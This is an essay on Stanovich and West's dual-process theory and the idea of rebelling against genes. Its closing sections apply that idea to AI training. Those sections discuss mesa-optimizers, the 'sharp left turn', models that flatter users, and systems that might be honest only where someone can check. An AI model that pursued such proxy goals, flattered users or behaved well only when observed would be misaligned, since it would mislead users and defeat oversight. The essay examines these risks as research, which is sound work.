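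Stanovich and West's example of probability matching has the same complication. Suppose a light is red 70% of the time and green 30% of the time, in random order, and people win a dollar for each correct guess. Someone who always guessed red would be right 70% of the time, but people tend to guess red about 70% of the time and green about 30%, so they are right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has shown that matching could be an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives can't displace once it is common. For instance, if all foragers went to the place where food was most likely, they would have to share it, and the few who went elsewhere might eat better. The habit could therefore have spread among competing foragers, but a person guessing colours alone in a laboratory loses money by matching, with no benefit to her genes.

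### Linda and the four cards

Stanovich and West's evidence comes from reasoning problems on which people's intuitions often disagree with logic or probability theory. In the best known of these, by Amos Tversky and Kahneman, Linda is a bright, outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared about social justice as a student. People rank several statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second of these can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

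Of the 150 students in Stanovich and West's study, 121 (80.7%) nevertheless ranked the second statement as more probable. Their average score on the SAT, an American university admissions test, was 82 points lower than that of the 29 students who avoided the error. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (an effect size of 0.746), which psychologists usually consider large.

The error may come partly from how people interpret the question. When "bank teller" appears in the same list as "feminist bank teller", it can seem to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman reworded the option to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, the share of people making the error fell from 85% to 57%.

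Stanovich and West also used the psychologist Peter Wason's four-card selection task. In its standard form, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, D, 3 and 7. People decide which cards to turn over to test the rule "If there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other." The correct choices are A and 7, because only a card with an A and a number other than 3 would break the rule. Most people choose A and 3, or A alone.

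In one version, the Destination Problem, the rule stated a supposed fact, as it does in Wason's original. Only 17 of 214 students chose correctly, and they scored 83 points higher on the SAT than the others, an effect size of 0.815. In another version, the rule said that a section manager must approve any sale over $30. 127 students chose correctly, and they scored only nine points higher than the rest, an effect size of 0.088, which is small enough to be due to chance. A rule about the legal drinking age gave an intermediate effect size of 0.347.

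Stanovich and West explain this pattern with their two systems. When students check sales against a shop's rule, intuition and analysis lead to the same cards, so weaker analytic ability matters little. In the Linda and Destination problems, intuition and analysis lead to different answers, and students with greater analytic ability are more likely to override their intuition.

### From test scores to personal interests

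They then offer a hypothesis that goes well beyond the test results. They suggest that System 1 responds to the Linda problem as it does because people's ancestors gained from guessing what speakers meant and cooperating with them. They regard such responses as closely tied to the interests of genes, and suggest that System 2 mainly serves the person. As evidence, they cite moderate correlations between scores on tests of analytic ability and both success at work and avoiding harmful behaviour. They conclude that when the two kinds of interest conflict, System 2 will tend to pursue the person's goals.

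The main difficulty is that the reasoning problems involve no conflict between genes and persons, since misjudging Linda's career doesn't help anyone have more children. The psychologist Klaus Oberauer pointed out that following the conventions of conversation helps people communicate, which benefits them as well as their genes. He thought a single reasoning system could explain the results. Such a system needs a quick way of selecting relevant information, and the description of Linda brings feminism to mind much more than banking. People with enough working memory can correct the resulting mistake. Oberauer's account therefore also predicts that students with high SAT scores will do better, but it doesn't assume that separate systems serve genes and persons.

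The correlation with success at work doesn't show that System 2 favours the person over the genes either. Success is good for the person, but for much of history it probably also helped people raise children. Researchers would need to find cases where the two kinds of interest diverge and test whether careful thought changes what people choose.

High scorers also don't always give the textbook answer. In another problem, one person in 1,000 has AIDS, and a test detects every case but gives a positive result for 5% of people without the disease. Among 1,000 people there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones, so a person who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. Yet students who put the chance above 90% had higher cognitive ability than those who put it below 10%.

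Stanovich and West considered whether the experimenters were applying the wrong standard or the students had misunderstood the question. They later found that the pattern partly reversed when they removed the confusing phrase "false positive rate". Confusing wording is a reasonable explanation, but it shows a weakness in their method. They count clever students' agreement with the textbook as support for it, but treat disagreement as a reason to doubt the standard or the wording. Stanovich and West accepted that such patterns are only weak evidence about which standard to apply.

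Analytic ability also leaves a great deal unexplained, since people who can override an intuition may not bother to. Even among students in the top quarter for cognitive ability, 55.6% made the error about Linda. Stanovich and West found that people's willingness to think carefully and consider other views predicted their performance on many such problems, after allowing for cognitive ability.

### Deliberate reasoning also evolved

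In *Rational distinctions and adaptations*, Over and Evans (2000) agree that the interests of genes and persons can differ, but ask how System 2 could be an adaptation if it mainly serves persons. An adaptation must have helped people or their relatives reproduce, not just improved their lives.

Stanovich and West use the leash metaphor to answer the objection. Flexible intelligence can increase reproduction on average even if it sometimes reduces it. Suppose that the ability to plan gave ancestral women an average of 0.3 more surviving children through better food and shelter, but 0.1 fewer because some of them planned ways to avoid dangerous pregnancies. The net gain of 0.2 would allow the ability to spread. This answers the objection, but it limits what Stanovich can claim. He could say that planning sometimes helped women avoid pregnancy, but not that it evolved for that reason.

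Over and Evans also raise a puzzle about heritability. Selection tends to remove genetic differences in important adaptations. Nearly everyone can learn to speak, for example, and those who can't have often suffered severe neglect. Genes account for much more of the variation in intelligence, which Stanovich and West link to System 2. This might suggest that System 2 isn't an adaptation.

Over and Evans themselves think a basic level of deliberate reasoning helped ancestors reproduce, especially when they faced new problems. The benefits of reasoning beyond that level may have spread to everyone. If a clever woman invented a better fish trap and her neighbours copied it, they would all eat better, and she might have no more surviving children than they did.

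Stanovich and West propose a different solution. They imagine rating behaviour both by how well it serves the genes and by how well it serves the person, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two ratings. If selection removed all the variation in the first rating, some would remain in the second. With ratings that follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the remaining share would be

1 − 0.8² = 0.36

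or 36% of the original variation. Stanovich and West speculate that the heritable differences in intelligence that remain today are differences in how well people achieve their own goals. This is possible, but the figure of 0.8 is only an illustration, and they had no measurements of either rating.

### Evolved function as the standard of rationality

Other critics object to judging human thinking by logic and probability theory. In *Reversing figure and ground in the rationality debate*, DeKay, Haselton and Kirkpatrick argue that evolved minds draw inferences that were adaptive but not necessarily logical. They appeal to error management theory, according to which selection favours a bias when one kind of mistake reduces fitness more than another. Suppose that fleeing from a harmless rustle lowers a rabbit's fitness by 1 unit and ignoring a fox lowers it by 200. The rabbit should flee whenever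 the chance of a fox is above 1 in 201, even though when the chance is close to that, it will nearly always be fleeing from nothing.

Stanovich and West largely agreed with this, but they denied that they regarded people as fundamentally irrational. In most situations, they said, the interests of genes and persons coincide, and System 1 serves both. Avoiding the fox, for example, benefits both the nervous rabbit and its genes. They think conflicts are rare but sometimes important, particularly in technological societies, where people often have to ignore familiar associations and reason abstractly. On this view, the "rebellion" consists of occasional corrections to a mind that usually serves the person well.

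In 2021, Cosmides and Tooby defended evolved function as the proper standard of rationality. They argue that whether something is rational depends on its goal. Eating charcoal, for example, is a foolish response to hunger but a sensible response to some poisons. Scientists, mathematicians and economists developed their standards of reasoning for recent purposes that had no influence on how the mind evolved, such as producing scientific knowledge. Cosmides and Tooby therefore judge a mental mechanism by how well it solves the problem it evolved to solve, using the kind of information our ancestors had.

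They think many apparent errors disappear under this standard. Suppose 4% of the trees in an orchard are apple trees with red fruit, 36% are cherry trees with red fruit, and no other trees have red fruit. People find it hard to work out the chance that a tree with red fruit is an apple tree. They do much better when they hear that someone walking through the orchard saw 50 trees with red fruit, of which five were apple trees and 45 were cherry trees. The answer is 10% in both cases, but people's ancestors encountered trees one at a time and never saw percentages.

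Stanovich and West had also found that when they asked about Linda in terms of numbers of people instead of probabilities, fewer students made the error, and the difference in cognitive ability between those who did and those who didn't almost vanished. They praised this line of research for showing that changing how a problem is presented can be as useful as changing how people think.

Cosmides and Tooby also argue that some versions of the card task are easier because people have an evolved mechanism for detecting cheats. Fewer than 25% of people choose correctly when the rule only describes something, but 65% to 80% do when it concerns an exchange, such as "If you borrow my car, then you must fill the tank with gas." In that case, people readily check on anyone who borrowed the car and anyone who left the tank empty. Stanovich and West could accept the cheat-detection explanation, since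 they too think that System 1 produces the correct answer to some problems about social rules.

The two sides disagree more clearly about a problem in which a disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 to one that has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the same programmes are described in terms of deaths, with 400 certain to die under the first, most people prefer the second. Cosmides and Tooby compare this to a hungry bird's choices. A bird that needs 100 seeds to survive the day should feed where it can count on about 200, but one that needs 300 should gamble on a place where the yield varies widely. They argue that mentioning deaths leads people to feel they must save more lives, which makes the gamble more attractive.

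This may well explain why people switch their choice when the description changes, but it leaves open whether they should. Because the same people live or die under either description, someone who cares how many survive has a reason to make the same choice both times, even if a mechanism that served her ancestors well leads her to switch. When Stanovich and West gave students both versions, most chose consistently, and those students had higher cognitive ability than the ones who switched.

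Cosmides and Tooby's own definition allows this reply because it makes rationality depend on a goal. A mechanism can therefore be well designed for an ancestral problem and still be bad at achieving what a person wants today. They recommend presenting medical risks as frequencies so that patients can make rational decisions. Evolved function is the right standard for finding out how a mechanism works, but whether a patient has chosen well depends on the patient's own goals.

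Stanovich and West add that people can't always change how a problem is presented to them. The best musician at a high school may be right to feel confident there, but at university she meets many others who are just as good. Her old confidence is now a poor guide to whether she should pursue a career in music, and she needs to notice this for herself.

### Two-system theories in 2026

The distinction between two kinds of thinking is still widely used. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of research on fast decision-making in artificial intelligence, describes System 1 as old and shared with animals and System 2 as recent and uniquely human. It also notes that the theory is controversial.

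Some of the controversy dates from the replies to Stanovich and West. Stephen Newstead doubted that the dozen theories they listed were all about the same two systems. Some researchers equated deliberate thinking with intelligence, while others measured a kind of rational thinking that was unrelated to intelligence. David Moshman pointed out that fast, automatic thinking can follow the rules of logic, as it does in ordinary conversation, and that people can apply rules of thumb slowly and deliberately.

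*The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) explains that classic theories expected an intuitive response first and a deliberate one later, whereas newer "dual process 2.0" models disagree about when the deliberate response appears. This matters for the SAT evidence because a student's score doesn't show whether she ranked the statements about Linda correctly by overriding an intuition or saw the right answer immediately because probability has become second nature to her.

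Theorists are still working out what separates the two kinds of process. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, propose that a simple process alongside a complex one helps an agent behave well by keeping the description of its behaviour short. *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory and two types of feedback* (2026) treats both as forms of feedback control, in which the slower process defines what counts as an error and the faster one has to work quickly enough to keep behaviour directed at the goal. Either theory could be true of an organism whose interests never conflicted with those of its genes, so evidence for two kinds of thinking does not by itself show that one of them serves the person's interests over the genes'.

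## Whether reflection can free people from evolved goals

People could use deliberate reasoning to examine their inherited desires and reject some of them, even if it did not evolve to favour the person over the genes. Richard Dawkins ended the first edition of *The Selfish Gene* (1976) by claiming that humans, alone on earth, can "rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators". In *How the Mind Works* (1997), the psychologist Steven Pinker called himself "a horrible mistake" by Darwinian standards, since he had chosen to have no children and had spent his time on reading, writing, research, friends, students and jogging. He added that he did not care whether these choices served his genes.

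The claim that people can rebel against their genes has weaker and stronger versions. The weakest is that people can act in ways that leave fewer copies of their genes. This is true but requires no reflection, since a beetle that tries to mate with a beer bottle does the same. A stronger version is that people can do this knowingly. French couples who practised withdrawal in the 1790s knew they would have fewer children, but they didn't know they would leave fewer copies of their genes, because nobody then knew what a gene was. Steven Pinker did know and stayed childless, so the stronger version is also true, but only of people who have learned some biology.

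The strongest claim is that people can have goals that natural selection did not shape at all. Stanovich may be making this claim or a weaker one when he writes that the rebellion will lead people to "define their own autonomous goals". Which one he means depends on how he thinks people revise their goals.

### Wanting to want

Stanovich builds on a 1971 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A desire to smoke is a first-order desire, and a wish not to have that desire is a second-order one. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move her to act. A doctor who treats addicts has a second-order desire but no second-order volition if she wants to feel a craving for heroin, to understand her patients, but doesn't want the craving to move her to take any.

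Frankfurt called a creature without second-order volitions a wanton. *Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, quotes him as saying that a wanton "does not care about his will". Stanovich counts babies and nonhuman animals as wantons. An addict who hates his addiction is not a wanton, because he wants to act on his desire to stay clean rather than on his craving. When he gives in to the craving, he does something he wants to do, but in Frankfurt's view he lacks free will, because he is not acting on the desire he wants to act on.

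To criticize a desire, people have to imagine not having it. In Beautiful Minds' *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, an interview from about twenty years after his book, Stanovich calls this ability cognitive decoupling and traces the idea to Alan Leslie's work on pretending. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone has to keep the pretence separate from what she knows about bananas. Similarly, a smoker who imagines life without the craving has to keep that imagined self separate from the self who wants a cigarette now. Stanovich thinks decoupling takes a lot of mental effort, and that evolution made it hard for a good reason, since an animal often lost in imaginary situations would neglect the real one.

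### A smoker's preferences

In a later book, *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*, Stanovich discusses a smoker named John, who prefers to smoke but wishes he preferred not to. John lacks what the philosopher Robert Nozick called rational integration, which requires a person's preferences to match the ones they want to have.

John can also ask whether he cares more about smoking or about losing the craving. If losing the craving matters more, he has a reason to join a quit-smoking programme, see his doctor and stay out of smoky bars, since he can't abolish the craving just by deciding to. If he discovers that smoking matters more, he will probably do little about the habit, and his wish to be rid of it may fade. Either outcome may bring his preferences into agreement, including the one in which he keeps smoking.

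John could logically evaluate this judgement too, and then evaluate that evaluation, but Stanovich doubts that most people can manage more than about three levels above the original desire.

Conflict between levels can also make people's choices less consistent. Economists usually call choices rational if they follow certain rules. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water. Stanovich argues that humans often do worse than bees by this standard. John may refuse a cigarette after reading about lung cancer and accept one in a bar an hour later, whereas a bee has no preferences about its own desires that could disrupt its choices. By the same standard, John would seem more rational if he stopped having preferences about his own desires.

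John's struggle isn't a rebellion against his genes, however. Selection never favoured smoking, and quitting might even leave him with more descendants. A better example is a manager who is inclined to give her nephew a job. Her fondness for relatives probably evolved because it helped copies of her genes to spread. She thinks favouring him would be unfair to the other applicants, so she asks a colleague to choose. Like John, she arranges things so that her inclination has less effect. Stanovich's account is a theory of self-criticism in general, which people can direct at a desire whether or not that desire serves their genes.

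### Repairing a boat at sea

Stanovich rejects the view, common among philosophers, that a person's highest-level desire expresses their true self. He argues that people can judge a desire only by relying on other desires and beliefs, any of which may be worse than the one they are judging. He borrows an analogy from the philosopher Otto Neurath, in which sailors have a boat with rotten planks and can't reach land, where repairs would be best. They can replace some planks while standing on others, but they may be standing on a rotten one.

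Many of the beliefs people rely on come from their culture. Dawkins coined the word "meme" for a piece of culture, such as a tune or a religious doctrine, that spreads when people copy it. Stanovich treats memes as a second kind of replicator, because a meme can spread without doing its hosts any good. A man starving himself on a guru's advice may sincerely wish he didn't want food. He should trust his hunger over that wish, even though the wish is a higher-order desire.

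Facts can help people decide which desires to trust, but only in combination with something they already care about. Evidence about lung cancer gives John a reason to quit smoking because he wants a long life. Bayesian Investor Blog's *Rebelling against our genes* credits Stanovich with showing that no easy rule decides which desire should have priority. It also finds his practical advice modest given his book's title. He mostly advises trusting reasoning and scientific methods over gut reactions when they conflict.

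### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

That advice would have served Huckleberry Finn badly. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck, a white boy, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Everyone Huck knows regards helping Jim as theft from Jim's owner. As Jim gets closer to freedom, Huck's conscience torments him, and he sets off in a canoe to report his friend. Then two armed men looking for runaway slaves ask him who is on the raft. He can't bring himself to tell them, and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he believes he has done wrong. But he realizes that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, so he resolves to stop worrying about right and wrong and do whatever is handiest.

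In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Jonathan Bennett (1974) describes Huck's decision not to turn in Jim, who has escaped slavery, as a victory of sympathy over a bad morality. By "bad" Bennett means only that he deeply disapproves of its principles, and he admits that he can't prove his own are better. He contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. Bennett thinks bad principles defeated sympathy in Himmler, so the ability to override a gut response can evidently make people much worse.

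Stanovich accepts that Huck was right to follow his feelings. In her review of *The Robot's Rebellion*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore explains that Stanovich blames Huck's guilt on memes Huck picked up without reflection. With more analytic ability and better ideas to think with, Huck could have rejected them.

Having better ideas matters more than the ability to reason analytically. In a 2006 review, the philosopher Sven Walter says that people who get the Linda problem wrong need a class in probability theory, and that exercising their analytical skills won't be enough. Similarly, Huck Finn would probably have handed Jim over if he had reasoned more carefully from the principles he had learned. In the *Beautiful Minds* interview, Stanovich himself puts more weight on stored knowledge, which he calls "mindware".

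But reflection and education don't guarantee a good result, since many educated men of the time had thought hard about slavery and defended it. Huck's sympathy was the better guide, and it probably also owed more to evolution. Jim was not a relative, and protecting him was dangerous, so Huck had little to gain reproductively. A feeling that evolved because it helped people's ancestors reproduce can lead someone to do good that has nothing to do with reproduction, and then he has no reason to want to be free of it.

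### Whether there is anything to rebel against

Stanovich accepts that genes don't want anything, which may make it seem that nobody can defy them. When he says a replicator succeeds, he means only that it becomes more common relative to its rivals. He chose the terms "robot", "survival machine" and "vehicle" because they are disturbing.

Stanovich's main claim loses nothing important without the idea that genes are tyrants. People can criticize desires they inherited, and they sometimes knowingly act in ways that make their genes rarer. But he says that the "ultimate purpose of humans in nature" is to be survival machines, and calls this a horror from which people need to escape. Here he seems to forget his own definition of a replicator's success. If success is only a change in proportions, nobody gave humans that purpose, and they have nothing to escape from.

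In *Break the shackles of genes and memes* (Times Higher Education, 2004), the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby objects that genes are the wrong level at which to look for the meaning of life. He says the best explanation of why his shirt is blue is that his wife chose it for him, not the physics of light and dyes. This is a good answer to Stanovich's horror. A mother's love for her daughter is no less real after she learns why such love evolved. Still, knowing where a desire came from can help people decide how far to trust it. A man who thinks his craving for sugar shows what his body needs may change his mind when he learns that the craving evolved where sugar was scarce.

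### Why reason should side with the person

Blackmore accepts most of Stanovich's analysis, including his view that the brain contains no inner self that is aware of everything and controls everything. She ended her own book on memes with the words "there is no one to rebel." But she asks why, if there is no such self, reason should side with the vehicle, the organism that carries the genes. Someone might argue rationally that humans are a scourge and put the whole ecosystem first. Others might care most about the survival of human genes, or think great science and literature more important than any organism.

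Her objection works if siding with the vehicle means putting a person's own survival and comfort first, because reasoning alone gives no grounds for ranking those above a forest. But Stanovich can reply that he means helping people pursue whatever goals they hold after reflection. An environmentalist who gives up her comfort for the forest would then be rebelling successfully, so she isn't a counterexample. The environmentalist doesn't need an inner self to do this, just as a country can amend its constitution without anyone in it being aware of everything or controlling everything.

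If this reply is right, a man who thinks carefully and decides to have as many descendants as possible is as free as Pinker, because he is also pursuing goals he holds after reflection. Stanovich's preference for persons over genes is therefore a value he brings to the subject, and he can't derive it from biology or from the structure of the mind. Most of his readers probably share it, which may be why he spends so little time defending it.

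### Where the wish for independence comes from

In a 2006 review of the book, Tom Clark suggests that the desire for autonomy may itself be an evolved trait. People who wanted to lead rather than follow may have won more status, resources and mates, and passed the desire on. Western culture also encourages this desire, with slogans such as "I did it my way". The rebellion might then itself be a product of genes and memes.

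Clark's evolutionary explanation for the love of independence is a guess, and it isn't obviously right, since a group may also drive out members who won't cooperate. Even if he is right, a desire that evolved doesn't necessarily aim at reproduction. A woman who inherited a love of independence from ambitious ancestors may use it to live alone on an island and write poetry, and so leave no descendants.

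Clark also reports Stanovich's own answer, that the self-examination is the point of the project, whether or not it ever reaches a settled conclusion. People can question any of their desires, including the desire to question, while knowing that they never chose to have it. Clark adds that knowing we are not self-made may be what gives us the most autonomy. This seems too hopeful. A woman who knows that flattery sways her can ask a friend to check her decisions, but learning that all her desires have causes gives her nothing so definite to do.

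The neuroscientist Steven Rose pressed Pinker on the same point in a debate that Edge published. Rose asked where the conflicting parts of the mind came from, if one of them can tell the genes to jump in the lake. Pinker denied that he was relying on a mind separate from the body, and his argument doesn't need one. Selection can produce many mechanisms with different proximate goals, and in new conditions one can override another and lower fitness. Pinker's curiosity and his affection for his friends presumably have evolutionary roots, as does any desire for children he may have had.

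The arguments for rebelling against genes don't support the claim that people can have goals that owe nothing to selection. Neurath's image of sailors rebuilding their ship at sea counts against it, because people have to judge each new goal by desires and beliefs they already have, and they start with ones they inherited or acquired through an inherited ability to learn. They can still end up far from where they began, as sailors who replace one plank at a time may eventually have none of the original planks left. Someone can devote her life to prime numbers or to saving a dying language, though selection never favoured either goal as such. She presumably took it up because it appealed to her curiosity, her pride or her love of the people who speak the language. To have a goal with no such history, she would have to adopt one that appealed to nothing she already cared about. Followers of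 Immanuel Kant think reason alone can give people goals in this way, but people would still be reasoning with brains that evolved.

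## Arguing from human evolution to other optimization processes

Natural selection gave people curiosity, and curiosity can lead someone to devote her life to prime numbers. Selection is an optimization process, meaning that it searches among variants and keeps those that score better on some measure. Training an artificial intelligence (AI) system is another, so researchers who worry about AI have asked whether the history of human goals can help predict the goals of trained machines. Some draw only a modest lesson from that history, while others use it to argue that advanced AI would probably wipe people out.

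### What a selection criterion leaves open

An optimization process's selection criterion is the measure by which it keeps or changes variants. For natural selection, this is reproductive success. The modest lesson is that we cannot infer what the product aims at from the selection criterion alone.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches among possible actions or plans for ones that score well on a standard represented inside it. The paper uses a bottle cap as an example of something that isn't an optimizer. The cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything, so good results alone don't show that a system is an optimizer.

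Calling people "only gene-copying machines" overlooks this distinction. The phrase describes how people came to exist, but we can't infer from it whether a particular woman wants children, a promotion or a quiet afternoon.

People often make the same mistake about language models, the AI systems that write text, when they say a model "only predicts the next token". A token is a word or part of a word. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, the network is given human writing and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Its error, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that did come next. If the text is "17 × 24 = 408" and the network gives 408 a probability of 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Training adjusts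 the parameters to reduce the loss, which falls to about 0.1 if the probability rises to 0.9.

One network might reach 0.9 by memorizing that line, and another by learning to multiply. Both have the same loss on the line, so the loss doesn't show which network can multiply. Saying that both predict the next token doesn't distinguish them either. That description also leaves out later stages of training, in which developers use other criteria, such as whether the model solves a problem or whether people like its answer.

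None of this shows what a language model aims at. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute point out that a system needn't get drunk to predict what drunk people will say, and needn't be friendly to imitate friendly people. By the same reasoning, a model that writes a good speech for a villain needn't be villainous. Some trained systems may have no aims at all. According to Hubinger and colleagues, image-classifying networks generally don't search for anything, although training optimized them to make few errors.

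### The argument that AI goals will diverge

The stronger argument begins with the claim that training selects behaviour and affects goals only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained system that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they translate as "below". If such a system pursues its own goal as well as possible, they write, its relation to the training process is

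θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the system's parameters, π_θ is the behaviour they produce, O_base is the selection criterion, and O_mesa is the system's own goal. In the first equation, training chooses the parameters whose behaviour scores best on the criterion. O_mesa doesn't appear in that equation, so two systems with different goals score equally well if they behave the same way in training.

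For example, a program might learn to find its way through mazes where every door is red. It earns a point for each door it reaches. A program that aims for doors and one that aims for red things will get the same score. In a maze with blue doors and red boxes, the first will go to a door and the second to a box.

The next premise is that training, like evolution, may favour goals that are easier to pursue than the criterion itself. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child would have to realize that doing so would slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also from the book's supplement. Their example is squirrels, whose ancestors had to store nuts before any of them could understand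 winter.

The next step in the argument is that such substitutes diverge from the criterion as abilities grow. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose goal is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. As long as the easiest dust to collect is on the floor, the robot cleans well. Once it finds that it can vacuum the soil out of a potted plant, it stops doing what its owners want, though its goal hasn't changed.

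In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares draws an analogy between human evolution and AI training. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they couldn't have reasoned about inclusive fitness. When their descendants became able to, they didn't adopt it as their reason for eating or having sex, and they invented condoms. Soares expects something similar once an AI system can master subjects far outside its training, a moment he calls the "sharp left turn". He predicts that the system's abilities will carry over to new situations but its alignment, its tendency to do what its makers want, will not.

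Soares thinks abilities will carry over better than goals because the same ways of reasoning work in many different environments, whereas nothing comparable pulls a system towards its makers' goals. An engineer with a false belief about steel may learn of her mistake when her bridge falls down, but she won't learn from the collapse that she should have wanted to build a hospital. The difference is plausible, but it matters most when nobody is checking the system's behaviour. While developers are still scoring that behaviour, they can correct some mistaken goals as well as mistaken beliefs.

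In the last step of the argument, Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI training tends to pick up whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour, even if it builds in unintended drives. Their example is language models that flatter their users. Training often rewarded answers that users liked, and those answers don't clearly separate "do what is genuinely helpful" from "do what makes people say you were helpful". On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares compared today's helpful AI to the human taste for sugar and fat, which led people to eat well until they invented Oreos and Doritos. He and Yudkowsky conclude that a superintelligent AI would pursue something strange and cause human extinction as a side effect.

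The maze and the robot show how a system could acquire the wrong goal, but not how often this will happen or that the result would be a catastrophe. A catastrophe would also require the system to pursue its goal very hard and be able to overcome anyone who tried to stop it, and the invention of condoms is no evidence for either. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues called evolution an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such divergence is possible, but they didn't expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny.

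### What evolution and training change

How much the human case can support depends on how closely natural selection resembles training. Developers mostly train neural networks by gradient descent. They calculate how the loss would change if each parameter were slightly different, and then adjust all the parameters in the direction that reduces it:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

where ∇L is the list of those calculated effects and η sets the size of the step.

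Evolution can resemble gradient descent. Jacob Buckman notes in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under a few assumptions, the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness. He adds that calculating a gradient directly is vastly more efficient than waiting for selection to follow it. The two processes also differ in what they change.

| | Natural selection | Gradient training |
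|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Genes, which influence how a brain grows and learns | The network's parameters |
| How often | Once a generation | After each batch of examples |
| Feedback | How many copies of the genes are left | A score chosen by developers, with a calculated correction for each parameter |

The human genome has about 3 billion bases. At two bits each, that comes to 750 megabytes, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, and much of it is repetitive. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times as much.

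Quintin Pope thinks these differences defeat the argument. A summary of his *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* explains that evolution acted on the human learning process through the genome. A person then learns for decades without further guidance from selection. If a brain makes two adjustments a second, it will make about 1.3 billion in twenty years, while selection changes the population's genes once. Training, by contrast, shapes what the network learns at every step.

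On this view, modern people have also inherited much the same drives as ancestral people but have learned everything else in modern conditions. A modern woman therefore resembles a second network trained from scratch on new data more than a finished network in unfamiliar surroundings, which would correspond to an ancestral woman who finished learning on the savanna and then moved to a city.

Pope adds that selection couldn't act against a liking for ice cream, because human ancestors never encountered any. Developers, by contrast, can penalize a model for behaviour they don't want.

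Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training and proposes a different comparison. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designed human beings 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high inclusive fitness. She gave them a powerful ability to learn and drives such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tested them in Africa, made some corrections, and left. When she returns in 2025, people are playing video games, taking hormonal birth control, and using Ozempic to suppress the hunger she gave them. Ev corresponds to the developers of an AI, and a human lifetime of learning corresponds to its training.

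Ev's story answers part of Pope's objection, since she designed the drives and the learning process deliberately and the results still surprised her. People also created most of the new conditions themselves. Byrnes attributes this to their ability to produce new ideas, pick out the good ones and build on them without limit. An AI system that could do the same would put itself in situations its developers had never tested. In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that publicly available models didn't yet have this ability to any significant degree, but he expected future ones to acquire it.

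The story's weakness is that the designer, Ev, stays away for 100,000 years. A designer who visited every week would have noticed when people first made ice cream. Byrnes accepts that supervision makes a considerable difference.

Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that natural selection differs from training a neural network, but they think some of the differences make matters worse. Ancestral humans benefited from seeming to be good friends. Their small genomes couldn't encode everything needed to fake friendship, so selection sometimes produced people who really cared about their friends, which was simpler. A large network can store a great many conversational patterns, so it may not need to care about anyone to seem friendly.

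Hubinger and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same bottleneck. Early humans couldn't learn about DNA from their senses, so a desire to spread their genes would have required an inborn description of genes. An AI system may be able to learn about its selection criterion from its training data. If so, training would need to build in less to produce a goal close to that criterion. If one difference can support both optimism and pessimism, researchers can't settle the matter just by listing differences. They need to know which effect is larger in the systems they are training.

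### Whether selection had a target

Kaj Sotala, another critic whom Byrnes discusses, argues that fitness measures the strength of selection and is not what selection targets. In sooty English cities, birds easily spotted pale peppered moths, so dark moths became common. When the air grew cleaner, pale moths spread again. Selection favoured first dark wings and then pale ones, and fitness only measures how strongly it favoured each.

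On this view, people still have the motives that selection favoured, including a liking for sweetness, an interest in sex and affection for children. If motives can survive the move from foraging bands to modern cities, developers who train a system to be honest might expect its honesty to last too. Developers can also keep rewarding the same thing, whereas selection on the moths reversed direction.

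Byrnes agrees that the drives have persisted, but replies that the behaviour they produce would still have astonished Ev. The maze example also supports another reply. A program that goes to red boxes has kept the disposition its training rewarded, and the criterion never changed, but its developers wanted it to go to doors. A system trained to give honest answers might likewise learn to be honest only where someone can check.

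Sotala's argument is still useful because it gives developers better questions. They can ask which behaviour earned rewards, in what circumstances, and what else could have produced that behaviour, rather than whether a system has absorbed "the" objective of its training. Tooby and Cosmides gave much the same advice about human behaviour when they told researchers to study mechanisms and cues.

### Whether humans are a success

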